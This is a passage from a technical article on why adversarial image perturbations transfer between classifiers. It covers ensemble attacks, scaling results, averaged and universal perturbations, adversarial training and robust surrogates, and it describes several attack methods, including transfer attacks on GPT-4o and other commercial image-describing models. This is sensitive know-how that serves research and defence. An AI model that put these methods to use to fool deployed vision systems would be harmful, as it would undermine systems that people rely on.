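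The researchers acknowledge that real networks do not differ by a neat random rotation. Many layers process each activation separately, so you can reorder their activations without changing the network's function, but you can't rotate them freely. Reordering alone is usually enough to misdirect a change to the activations, so the argument doesn't depend on the networks differing by a random rotation.

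Why an attack fails to transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. In some transfer attacks, such as those on public backbones that Arakelyan and colleagues tested, the attacker chooses pixel changes by their effect on a surrogate's internal representation. The attacker still changes only the image, which the victim then processes in its own way. Rotated representations can't explain why a pixel attack fails to transfer, because two networks that compute the same function must fail on exactly the same perturbed images. If a pixel perturbation fools one network and not another, the networks must compute different functions near that image, even if they agree closely on the test set.

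## Why do attacks on many models look more meaningful than attacks on one?

The gradient of a single network mixes patterns that other networks also respond to with patterns that only this network responds to. When an attacker averages the gradients of many networks, the shared patterns add up while the individual ones mostly cancel. Shared patterns therefore make up more of the perturbation, which explains why ensemble attacks transfer better. This can also explain why the attacks look more meaningful to people, but only if people recognise the shared patterns.

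### Averaging gradients

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that, for a given image and target class, the gradient of surrogate $i$ is a sum of three parts:

$$g_i = s + u + n_i$$

Every model trained for the task has the part $s$, whatever images it learned from. The part $u$ comes from the dataset, so only models trained on the same images share it. The part $n_i$ belongs to one model and comes from accidents such as its starting weights. Let all these parts be at right angles to each other, with squared lengths of 1, 1 and 8. (Right angles are a fair assumption for unrelated patterns, since two random directions among 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003.)

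A single gradient then has a squared length of 10, and $s$ supplies only a tenth of it. Averaging $T$ models trained on one dataset leaves $s$ and $u$ as they were. The individual parts add up to a squared length of $8T$, and dividing the sum by $T$ reduces this to $8/T$. The cosine between the averaged gradient and $s$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 8/T}}$$

If each model has its own dataset, $u$ also varies from model to model and shrinks in the same way, so the cosine is

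$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1 + 8)/T}}$$

| Number of surrogates | Cosine with $s$, one shared dataset | Cosine with $s$, separate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Averaging over more models can't remove $u$ if they all learned from the same images, because each one contributes an identical copy of it. With 64 such models, nearly half of the average's squared length is still $u$, and adding more would barely improve it.

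Comparing the patterns from two ensembles of different models can be a misleading way to check for $s$. The averaged gradients of two ensembles of 64 models have a cosine of 0.94 when all the models share one dataset and 0.88 when every model has its own. The shared-dataset ensembles agree more but are further from $s$.

This calculation does not take human perception into account. If $s$ is as meaningless to people as the worst-case pattern for the classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier, averaging only produces a cleaner copy of it. But $u$ may be easy to recognise. If nearly all the ships in a dataset are on open water, an attack aiming for "ship" may add something like a horizon, which people would recognise even though it reflects a peculiarity of that dataset.

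### From one surrogate to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of ensemble size in their 2024 scaling study. They attacked ensembles of increasing size drawn from 64 pretrained classifiers, which ranged from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to vision transformers. They perturbed 100 images towards each of five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird) with a budget of 8/255, then tested the perturbed images on models outside the ensemble.

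Over this range, the success rate was roughly

$$\alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates. $C$ is the fitted rate for a single surrogate, because $\log 1 = 0$, and $\alpha$ depends on the victim and the target class. Every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. For example, if one surrogate succeeded 10% of the time and each doubling added 8 points, 64 surrogates would succeed 58% of the time, because 64 is six doublings.

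The mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the target class, so the line typically missed by 5 or 6 percentage points. With 100 images, sampling alone would move a 50% success rate by about 5 points, so a much better fit was unlikely. The line must eventually flatten because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 because success otherwise reached its ceiling too quickly to show a trend.

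They also proved a theorem about why more surrogates help. It assumes a whole population of models, from which the attacker draws surrogates independently. Let $x^*$ be the perturbed image with the lowest average loss $\mathbb{L}$ over the population, and let $\hat{x}$ be the image that minimises the average loss over the $T$ surrogates. The central limit theorem says that an average over $T$ independent draws is typically wrong by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Applying this to the gradient at $x^*$, and treating the loss near $x^*$ as a quadratic bowl, gives

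$$\hat{x} - x^* = O(1/\sqrt{T}), \qquad \mathbb{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{L}(x^*) = O(1/T)$$

Several of the assumptions are idealised. The 64 classifiers, which include eight RegNets and seven plain VGG networks, are not independent draws from any distribution. The proof sets the gradient at $x^*$ to zero, although the best image within a budget usually lies at the budget's edge, where the gradient is not zero. The proof also assumes that the optimiser finds the minimum.

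Where the theorem holds, it gives a reason to expect improvement from adding surrogates, but it does not produce the logarithmic formula that describes what Liu and colleagues measured. If the excess loss is proportional to $1/T$, going from one surrogate to two removes half of it, while going from 32 to 64 removes less than 2% of the original amount. Under the logarithmic formula, both doublings help equally. The theorem also does not specify what $x^*$ looks like. If the whole population learned from one dataset, $x^*$ also exploits that dataset's peculiarities.

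### When surrogates pull in opposite directions

In the illustration, the individual parts of the gradients are at right angles and only dilute each other. The gradients of real surrogates can also have opposite signs at the same pixel. Suppose raising a pixel value helps the attack on one surrogate by 0.9 per unit and hurts the attack on another by 0.8. The sum is +0.1, so an attack that uses only its sign raises the value by a full step and loses nearly as much on the second surrogate as it gains on the first. With many surrogates, such conflicts can keep the attack from making much progress.

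Liu and colleagues therefore used an optimiser called SSA-CWA, which goes through the surrogates one at a time. For each surrogate, it makes several copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies, averages the gradients over these copies, and rescales the result so that surrogates with large gradients don't dominate. It then changes the image by a small step and uses the changed image for the next surrogate. After a full round, it uses the total change as the direction for the real update. Like sharpness-aware minimisation, this method favours flat regions of the loss.

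Attack success depended on the optimiser as well as the number of surrogates. The straight-line trend appeared only with optimisers that reduce disagreement between gradients. A simpler attack, which follows the summed gradient with momentum, also improved with more surrogates, but it did worse and did not follow the line.

The formula for combining the surrogates also matters. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) used the geometric mean of the models' probabilities. In the earlier example, two surrogates give the target class probabilities of 99% and 0.01%. If there are only two classes and their geometric means are rescaled to add up to 100%, the loss is 2.4, compared with 0.7 from averaging the probabilities and 4.6 from averaging the losses.

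### Do the perturbations really come to resemble the target class?

In the pictures mentioned earlier, the target object becomes clearer as the ensemble grows. Liu and colleagues also attacked all 64 classifiers with a budget of 64/255, eight times their usual one. The resulting images contain fur for cats, tyres for cars, cargo for ships, antlers for deer and feathers for birds. The researchers concluded that a large ensemble extracts features of the target class that many models share, rather than quirks of a few.

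This is plausible and fits the averaging argument, but the pictures are weak evidence by themselves. No one asked people to rate them. A reader who knows that a pattern is supposed to be a deer will look for antlers, and may find them in patterns that would otherwise mean nothing. A fair test would hide the target and ask viewers to choose among the five classes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

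Another problem is that the surrogates had similar training data. Of the 64 classifiers, 62 were trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and the other two were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet. The study is therefore close to the shared-dataset column of the table, and the growing resemblance could be to birds in general or to birds as they appear in ImageNet.

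Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o using twelve CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, as surrogates. These models were trained on four different datasets, and success still grew with the logarithm of the ensemble size, so that trend is probably not specific to ImageNet. However, all four datasets consist of material from the web and probably overlap. The experiment also measured only whether the attacks succeeded, not how they looked.

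The optimiser might also affect how the perturbations look, since it averages over altered copies of the image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) showed how much such choices matter when changing images to match a written description according to CLIP models. Changing the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random shifts and noise, and using three CLIP models instead of one, gave the images some structure, but they still lacked coherence. They looked natural only when the method also built them from components at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. One model was then enough to produce natural-looking pictures, and averaging three improved them only slightly.

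If Liu and colleagues used the same optimiser for every ensemble size in their pictures, the optimiser alone can't explain why larger ensembles gave clearer objects. But it could determine how many surrogates the attack needs before anything becomes visible. An experiment would separate these explanations if it compared one dataset with several, and one optimiser with another, and had people judge the images without knowing the target.

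### What people recognise in averaged perturbations

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people labeled averaged perturbations. The researchers made ten slightly noisy copies of each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, and computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph into a single pattern, which they magnified and showed without the photograph. Forty-eight people, twelve for each quarter of the patterns, chose a label from the list of 20 classes. When the researchers left out the best and worst scorer in each group, the remaining participants picked the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

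They recognised the original object, not a wrong class. An untargeted attack lowers the evidence for the correct label. The averaged pattern for a shark looks like a shark in reversed contrast, so adding it to the photograph weakens the shark's outline. The experiment therefore shows that averaging can make a perturbation recognisable, but not that ensemble attacks come to resemble a target.

Menn and colleagues had no budget to test people on perturbations from a single network, so they made that comparison with a VGG-16 that was not among the 270 networks. It identified the photograph's class from 5.5% of the single-network perturbations, which is about chance level, and from 56.0% of the averaged ones. These figures are for an attack much like projected gradient descent, and two other attacks showed the same contrast.

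The averaged patterns were also much stronger attacks. After rescaling every pattern to change each pixel value by 0.02 (about 5/255), the researchers tried them on four test networks that had classified 81.8% of the photographs correctly. Patterns from one ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 63.3%, even though that network was one of the four. The averaged patterns lowered it to 13.2%.

Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable part does the damage by cutting each pattern along the outline of the object. Perturbing only the object left the test networks 32% to 37% accurate, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background left them 61% to 69% accurate, although the background was larger. Location clearly matters, but any perturbation would probably do more damage on the object than beside it. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the visible shape from that of other patterns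 in the same area.

The recognisable shapes were still visible, though fainter, when the researchers left out the noisy copies. Averaging over networks without these copies also made perturbations from different attack methods more alike. The cosine between perturbations from two methods, measured over the object, rose from between 0.13 and 0.31 for single networks to between 0.40 and 0.58 for the averages. We would expect this from the illustration if the individual parts cancel. But all the networks were ImageNet classifiers, so the perturbations could equally have converged on $s + u$ or on $s$.

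Menn and colleagues suggest that each network may learn only part of what distinguishes a class, so averaging also assembles an object from incomplete pieces. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) supports this with patterns for "snowmobile" made without a limit on perturbation size. Even models from one family produced visibly different patterns, and a perturbation generator trained against several of them transferred better than one trained against any one model.

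Averaging worked less well for targeted attacks. When the target class was similar to the original, the results were recognisable. A Siamese cat gained orange fur and stripes when the target was "tiger", and a hen's crest grew larger and redder when the target was "cock". When the classes were very different, such as a car and a snake, the features tended to cancel out, because there are many ways to make a car more like a snake and the attacks on different networks used different ones.

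This seems to contradict the scaling pictures, in which attacks on ensembles produced cats and ships in unrelated photographs. The results probably differ because Menn and colleagues computed the perturbations separately and then averaged them, while an ensemble attack optimises one perturbation throughout. Once a faint snake has begun to form in one place, the next gradient from every surrogate is computed on that image, and strengthening the existing snake may be easier than starting another. This can't happen when the perturbations are averaged only after they are finished.

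### When more surrogates make no difference

Attacks on larger ensembles do not transfer better in every experiment. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which compared changes to pixels with changes to activations, used one, three, five and seven surrogates. Transfer success for pixel attacks did not seem to depend on the number of surrogates.

Their surrogates and victims were ResNet-18s trained on the same images from different random seeds. Such networks probably have smaller individual parts than 64 assorted architectures do. If $n_i$ in the illustration has a squared length of 1 instead of 8, the cosine with $s$ rises only from 0.58 with one model to 0.68 with seven, because there is much less to cancel. The contrast with the snowmobile patterns is not necessarily a conflict, since members of one model family can differ much more than copies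 trained from different seeds.

These perturbations lost little or no effectiveness on other networks, so extra surrogates could hardly improve transfer, and this ceiling could have hidden any remaining gain. The budgets were very large, ranging from 0.25 (about 64/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1) to 1, which on that scale lets the attacker replace the image entirely. Each perturbation also had to work on 20 images of the same class at once, which may have raised transfer for the reason given earlier.

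Finally, going from one surrogate to seven takes fewer than three doublings, while going from one to 64 takes six, so the logarithmic formula predicts less than half as much gain with seven surrogates as with 64. Any of these differences could explain the result. An experiment that changed only the mixture of architectures, at a budget of 8/255, would show whether diversity is the main explanation.

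### Averaging over images and viewing conditions

Attackers can get recognisable patterns from one model by averaging over images instead. To make a universal perturbation, the attacker minimises the average loss over $K$ images that all receive the same change:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x_k + \delta), t)$$

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, computed targeted perturbations of this kind on a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes. When magnified, the patterns contained shapes resembling birds, mushrooms, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars and trucks. Perturbations computed for one image at a time, on the same network and with the same size limit, looked like noise.

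Park and colleagues checked whether the network responds to the parts that people recognise. They cut random 80-by-80-pixel squares from a universal perturbation and added each one to test images by itself. The squares that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target class. The researchers judged this likeness by eye, but the comparison at least links it to the network's behaviour. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, while the effect of ordinary perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

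These recognisable perturbations transferred worse than the noisy ones. Park and colleagues took only the images on which the perturbation had fooled the surrogate and tested them on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. On both models, ordinary perturbations produced the target label more often than universal ones did, for every class. Universal perturbations also did worse in the relabelling experiment. A new classifier reached 74.5% accuracy on clean photographs when trained on images with ordinary perturbations and 23.2% when trained on images with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

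Changing $K$, the number of images in the average, shows that appearance and predictive content do not change together.

| Images averaged ($K$) | Accuracy of the new classifier on clean photographs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

The target class became obvious only when averaging over around 64 images, and by then most of the predictive content was gone. Averaging only over images of a single class hardly helped, with an accuracy of 23.9%.

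The averaging argument can account for this if we distinguish averaging over models from averaging over images. Averaging over models removes whatever differs between them, which is the part that can't transfer. Averaging over images for a single model removes what is specific to each image but keeps that model's quirks. Some of what it removes is useful for transfer, because the best way to make a particular photograph look like a bird to many models may depend on the photograph. Averaging over images can therefore make an attack more recognisable but less transferable.

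Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) also averaged over viewing conditions when they made their adversarial patch, a printable sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster" when placed beside another object, such as a banana. They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, and it looks like a brightly coloured, distorted toaster. Menn and colleagues cite the patch and work by Athalye and colleagues from the same year as evidence that averaging over transformations makes attacks more durable and closer to human perception.

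Unlike an ordinary perturbation, a patch can change the pixels in its small area by any amount, so the optimiser can draw an object there. A photograph of a toaster would meet the same requirements, at least in part. The patch's toaster-like appearance is therefore less surprising than a recognisable pattern in a perturbation limited to 8/255, and it may be due as much to the lack of a limit on pixel changes as to the averaging.

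Some attacks average over both images and models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) made universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255, using pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP image encoders (the half of a CLIP model that processes images). Running every encoder at every step would be slow, so the program picks a few each time, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least and those rarely picked before. Larger pools gave better transfer to other models, datasets and tasks. However, the program also used more encoders per step with the larger pools (4, 8 and 16 respectively), so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of pool size.

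### Measuring "semantic" content

Since 2025, several groups have tried to make perturbations meaningful on purpose, because they think meaningful ones transfer better. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined perturbations that had failed against commercial models that describe images. They found that these were spread almost evenly over the image and had values that followed a nearly uniform distribution, which they took as a sign that the perturbations lacked "semantic" detail, meaning recognisable content.

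The distribution of values is a poor measure of meaning, because shuffling a picture's pixels destroys the picture without changing the distribution. The maps of where the perturbation is concentrated are more informative, but a concentrated pattern can still be meaningless. The researchers also showed magnified perturbations with increased sharpness and colour saturation, but did not ask people to identify them.

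Their attack, M-Attack, is better evidence than their diagnosis. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the perturbed image and enlarges it to full size. It then changes the pixels so that three CLIP encoders represent the crop more like a chosen target image, or a crop of it. Since every crop has to resemble the target, the perturbation can't depend on one exact arrangement of the whole image. Matching whole images gave the closest match on the surrogates but the worst transfer, a clear case of fitting the surrogates too closely.

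Using one encoder instead of three reduced M-Attack's success by about 40%. CLIP's transformer encoders divide an image into square patches. Those with patches 14 or 16 pixels wide produced fine detail in the pictures, while one with 32-pixel patches preserved the overall structure. This resembles how Menn and colleagues proposed that incomplete features combine. An attack on an ensemble can therefore look more complete than an attack on any one of its members for reasons other than noise cancelling out.

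A follow-up, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), found that much gradient noise remained. Gradients from two successive crops were almost at right angles, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The researchers attributed this partly to the sensitivity of vision transformers to small shifts. Their improved attack reduces this noise and transfers better. Using many crops of one image can therefore provide some of the benefit of using many models, but it can't remove a quirk that a surrogate shows in every crop.

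An attacker can also train a single surrogate to agree with another model. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, briefly retrained a ResNet-50 so that its output probabilities matched those of a ResNet-18. Perturbations from the retrained network transferred better and contained more low-frequency content, meaning broad, gradual changes across the image rather than fine grain. The researchers described this content as semantic because earlier work had linked low frequencies to semantic content.

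Low frequency is only a rough stand-in for meaning. Blurred static has plenty of low-frequency content without showing anything, and recognisable details such as a cat's whiskers have very little. The retraining also made the network's loss smoother, shrinking the average gradient on clean images from 0.056 to 0.032. A smoother loss might favour gradual changes whether or not they show anything recognisable.

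Other researchers have incidentally noticed recognisable content in M-Attack's perturbations. *VEAttack* (2025), which presents a less visible attack, points to word-shaped marks in the sky of one M-Attack image. When Fort and Whitaker generated images with CLIP models, the images tended to spell out the requested object instead of showing it, so they set the optimiser to move away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". People can read such words, and different CLIP models respond to them, but the tendency probably comes from training on web images with captions. In the illustration's terms, at least part of this readable content belongs to $u$, the dataset, and not to $s$.

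## Can an attack on a single model look meaningful too?

An attack on one model can produce recognisable parts of the target class if that model has learned to resist small perturbations. Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, so the model gives those patterns less weight. An attacker then has to alter larger and stronger patterns, which people are more likely to recognise.

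### What adversarial training leaves out

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) works through a simple case. Each input has one strong measurement, which equals the label $y$ (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ faint measurements, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 3,072 and $\eta$ is 0.072, each faint measurement is almost useless alone, but their average gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the faint measurements over the strong one.

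An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.144, twice $\eta$, makes each faint measurement point to the wrong class, and accuracy falls below 0.1%. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong measurement, which would have to move by more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained to minimise the loss under attack relies on the strong measurement instead, and scores 95% both without an attack and under any attack smaller than 1.

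Fooling the ordinary classifier takes thousands of tiny shifts, while fooling the robust one takes a single large change in one place. But the mathematics doesn't require the strong measurement to be meaningful to people. If every photograph of one class had a wide green border, a model would still use the border after adversarial training, and people would see it without connecting it to the class. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore small pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them should be closer to human vision. Such training removes one difference between models and people but doesn't guarantee that they use the same remaining features.

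### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of real networks as images. Compared with gradients from ordinary networks, those from adversarially trained networks looked much more like something a person would pick out. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Changing an image step by step along them towards a target class makes it resemble that class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network gives a grainy version of the original.

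Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether this happens only with adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging a network's output over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+z)]$$

Here $f$ is the underlying network and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. To attack a smoothed ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they averaged the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The images came to resemble the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network. The attack tended to produce a single object when the noise was strong, and to scatter features of the class over the image when it was weaker. Averaging over noisy copies resembles averaging over many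 models, but it uses one network and averages over points near a single image. The underlying network was also trained on noisy images, which could by itself have improved its gradients.

The perturbations in these pictures are large. Kaur and colleagues allowed a total length of 40, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a 224-by-224 image, this is a root-mean-square change of about 26/255, while a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can't be longer than about 12. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, likewise notes that the resemblance is especially visible at very large sizes (*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, 2020), well above those used in training. The pictures therefore show which way the gradients lead, not what a person would notice at an ordinary budget. (The next section covers experiments that asked people.)

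Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures without a starting photograph. They drew each starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so it probably already had some of the class's typical colours and layout. The results resembled the target class but were often incoherent. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes. Aligned gradients are still useful for generating images. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), researchers adversarially trained the classifier that guides their image generator, expecting its gradients to add more convincing features of the requested class.

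### Why the gradients resemble images

Since smoothing and adversarial training have similar effects, robustness itself probably explains them. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that these effects depend on the kind of change a model resists. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible images. A model has off-manifold robustness if it responds less to changes that leave this region than to changes within it.

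A toy example shows why this affects the gradient. Suppose an image is a list of three numbers, the third is 0 in every real image, and a network's score is $2x_1 + 5x_3$. Ordinary training can't correct the weight of 5, because that weight has no effect on the score when $x_3$ is 0. An attacker who follows the gradient mostly changes $x_3$ and produces something unlike any real image. Adversarial training also perturbs $x_3$, so the weight of 5 now raises the loss without improving accuracy, and training shrinks it. The weight on $x_1$ also raises the loss when $x_1$ is perturbed, but the network can't tell the classes apart without it. The gradient then points mainly along $x_1$, a direction in which real images vary.

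Srinivas and Bordt proved that off-manifold robustness makes gradients lie approximately on the data manifold. They confirmed that models have this robustness after adversarial training, randomised smoothing or direct penalties on the size of the gradient. Their theory also fits the earlier account of non-robust features. A pattern that separates two classes by a very small amount is a direction in which images hardly vary, so it is nearly off the manifold even though it predicts the label.

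More robustness is not always better, because models with weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, as Srinivas and Bordt classify them, differ in accuracy and alignment. In the toy example, a heavy enough penalty would shrink the weight on $x_1$ as well. Srinivas and Bordt measured alignment by comparing a model's gradients with those of generative models, which learn the distribution of images, and not by asking people. A generative model also learns the peculiarities of its dataset, so a high alignment score could partly reflect those peculiarities.

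### Fragile patterns inside recognisable ones

If robust models respond to recognisable patterns, ordinary models might respond to parts of the same patterns. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features are such parts. For example, a network might identify dogs by the fine texture of the nose. The texture belongs to a visible dog, but a small perturbation can alter it, and the alteration looks like noise when shown alone. The alternative is that non-robust features are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the visible object.

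To test this, they trained classifiers on the perturbed, relabelled images from Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, so that the classifiers would learn mainly fragile patterns. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt to match the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, which should contain only robust patterns. If the two kinds of pattern were unrelated, the classifiers would do no better than chance.

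| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | ImageNet-9 (chance 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 21% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Fixed wrong targets | 11% to 14% | 22% to 24% |

The ranges cover rebuilt images from networks with four levels of robustness. ImageNet-9 is a reduced set of nine animal groups. As in the original experiment, the results for fixed wrong targets are more convincing. They are clearly above chance on ImageNet-9 but only slightly above it on CIFAR-10.

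Crawford and colleagues give evidence that images rebuilt in this way still contain non-robust features, which weakens the conclusion. The classifiers may have recognised separate fragile patterns that the rebuilding failed to remove, rather than small parts of robust ones. Entanglement is a plausible explanation of the ImageNet-9 scores, but the test doesn't rule out this simpler explanation.

Another result from the same work is more directly relevant to transfer. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 58.3% of test images rebuilt using features from an ordinary network, and 79.9% of those rebuilt using features from a very slightly robust one. Ordinary networks thus seem to share more features with a slightly robust network than with each other.

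### Slightly robust surrogates

This suggests using a slightly robust network as the surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon did this with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They perturbed 1,000 photographs towards random target classes with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of perturbed photographs that each victim network assigned to the target class.

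| Surrogate's training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, perturbation length 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial, perturbation length 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255. Training against such perturbations still raised the transformer's rate from 3.9% to 33.4%. CLIP's rate also increased, although its training did not use ImageNet labels.

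Even the ordinary surrogate did far better here than the single surrogates in Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiments (at most 4%). This is partly because the attack took 300 steps, applied random transformations to the image and maximised the target's score directly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the ordinary surrogate's success rate on VGG-16 fell from 40.0% to 9.6%. Targeted transfer from one ordinary network is therefore less rare than the early results suggest, at least between convolutional networks at this budget.

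Success against ordinary convolutional victims peaked at a length of about 0.1 and then declined. Springer and colleagues think that a very robust surrogate no longer responds to many of the fragile patterns that ordinary victims use, so its perturbations don't change those patterns. Their comparison of internal representations supports this. They perturbed images so that the surrogate's representation of each would match its representation of an unrelated photograph, then measured how closely the victim's representations of the two images matched. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.53 at a length of 0.1, then fell back to 0.33 at a length of 5. When the victims were themselves adversarially trained, attacks succeeded more often as the surrogate became more robust.

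So the surrogate whose attacks transfer best to ordinary models is not necessarily the one whose perturbations look most meaningful. The striking pictures come from more robust networks and larger perturbations. Springer and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise anything in the perturbations from their slightly robust surrogates.

### Do robust networks learn the same features?

If adversarial training removes most of the patterns a network could use, different networks should end up with similar features. Measuring this is harder than it sounds. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activations of two networks on the same images:

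$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F \, \|B^\top B\|_F}$$

Each row of $A$ and $B$ holds one network's activations for one image, with each column's average subtracted. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the representations are the same apart from rotation and scale.

CKA can give two networks a high similarity score even if they use different features, because different features often occur together. Suppose one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Both respond to the same ordinary photographs, so their CKA score will be high. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, therefore rebuilt images to contain only the features that one network uses. As Jones explains in *a better index of similarity*, a picture of a toucan altered to match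 a cat in the tail-detecting network gains a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, so the ear-detecting network doesn't respond to it. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks* (2022).

Across nine ordinary ImageNet architectures, the average similarity was 0.67 on unaltered photographs and much lower on rebuilt images. Similarity increased as the networks became more robust, even between different architectures. Jones and colleagues also found that a robust network's features overlap those of many ordinary networks, and that this overlap is asymmetric. This fits the transfer results for slightly robust surrogates.

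Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) retested the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using four similarity measures and three datasets, and found that it holds less broadly. On rebuilt images, more robust networks were more similar to each other on all three datasets. On unaltered images, this was clear only for ImageNet, and not for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Robust networks also agreed less often than standard networks on the labels of ordinary photographs. Some of this is expected because less accurate networks make more mistakes to disagree about. But when Klabunde and colleagues retrained only the final layer of robust ImageNet networks, those networks agreed more often than standard networks did, even though their accuracy fell. The robust networks had apparently learned similar features but combined them differently in the final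 layer. An attack that alters those features could therefore disturb two robust networks in similar ways and still produce different labels.

### Thirty-six adversarially trained models

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) tested transfer between robust models on a larger scale. The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions. They tested transfer from eight surrogates (four architectures, each with both kinds of training) to sixteen larger victims, using untargeted perturbations of 2,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. The table adds the victims' average accuracy before the attack, calculated from the published results for each model.

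| Surrogates | Victims | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 |

The researchers emphasise the 13.2%, which they take as a sign that robust models share a weakness. But robust victims were 14 points less accurate to begin with, and perturbations from robust surrogates lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same number of points, though robust victims lost a larger share of their initial accuracy (80% against 66%). The clearest difference is in the third row, where perturbations from ordinary surrogates did little damage to robust victims, as one would expect if those perturbations mostly alter fragile patterns that robust models no longer use.

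Against ordinary victims, robust surrogates had an average advantage of only 6 points, and the advantage reversed when the surrogate and victim were closely related. For example, attacks made on the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the ordinary EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4% accuracy, while attacks made on the robust B0 reduced it only to 22.9%. The related pairs of DenseNets and vision transformers showed the same reversal. Related ordinary models probably share fragile patterns that come from their architecture, and adversarial training removes these patterns from the surrogate.

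To explain the transfer, the researchers mapped which parts of an image most affected each network's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet's map highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary DenseNet's highlighted feather texture and patches of background. These maps suggest why robust perturbations might look more meaningful, but they are a few examples judged by eye. They also show what influences a network on a clean photograph rather than what an attack adds.

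### One robust surrogate in place of many

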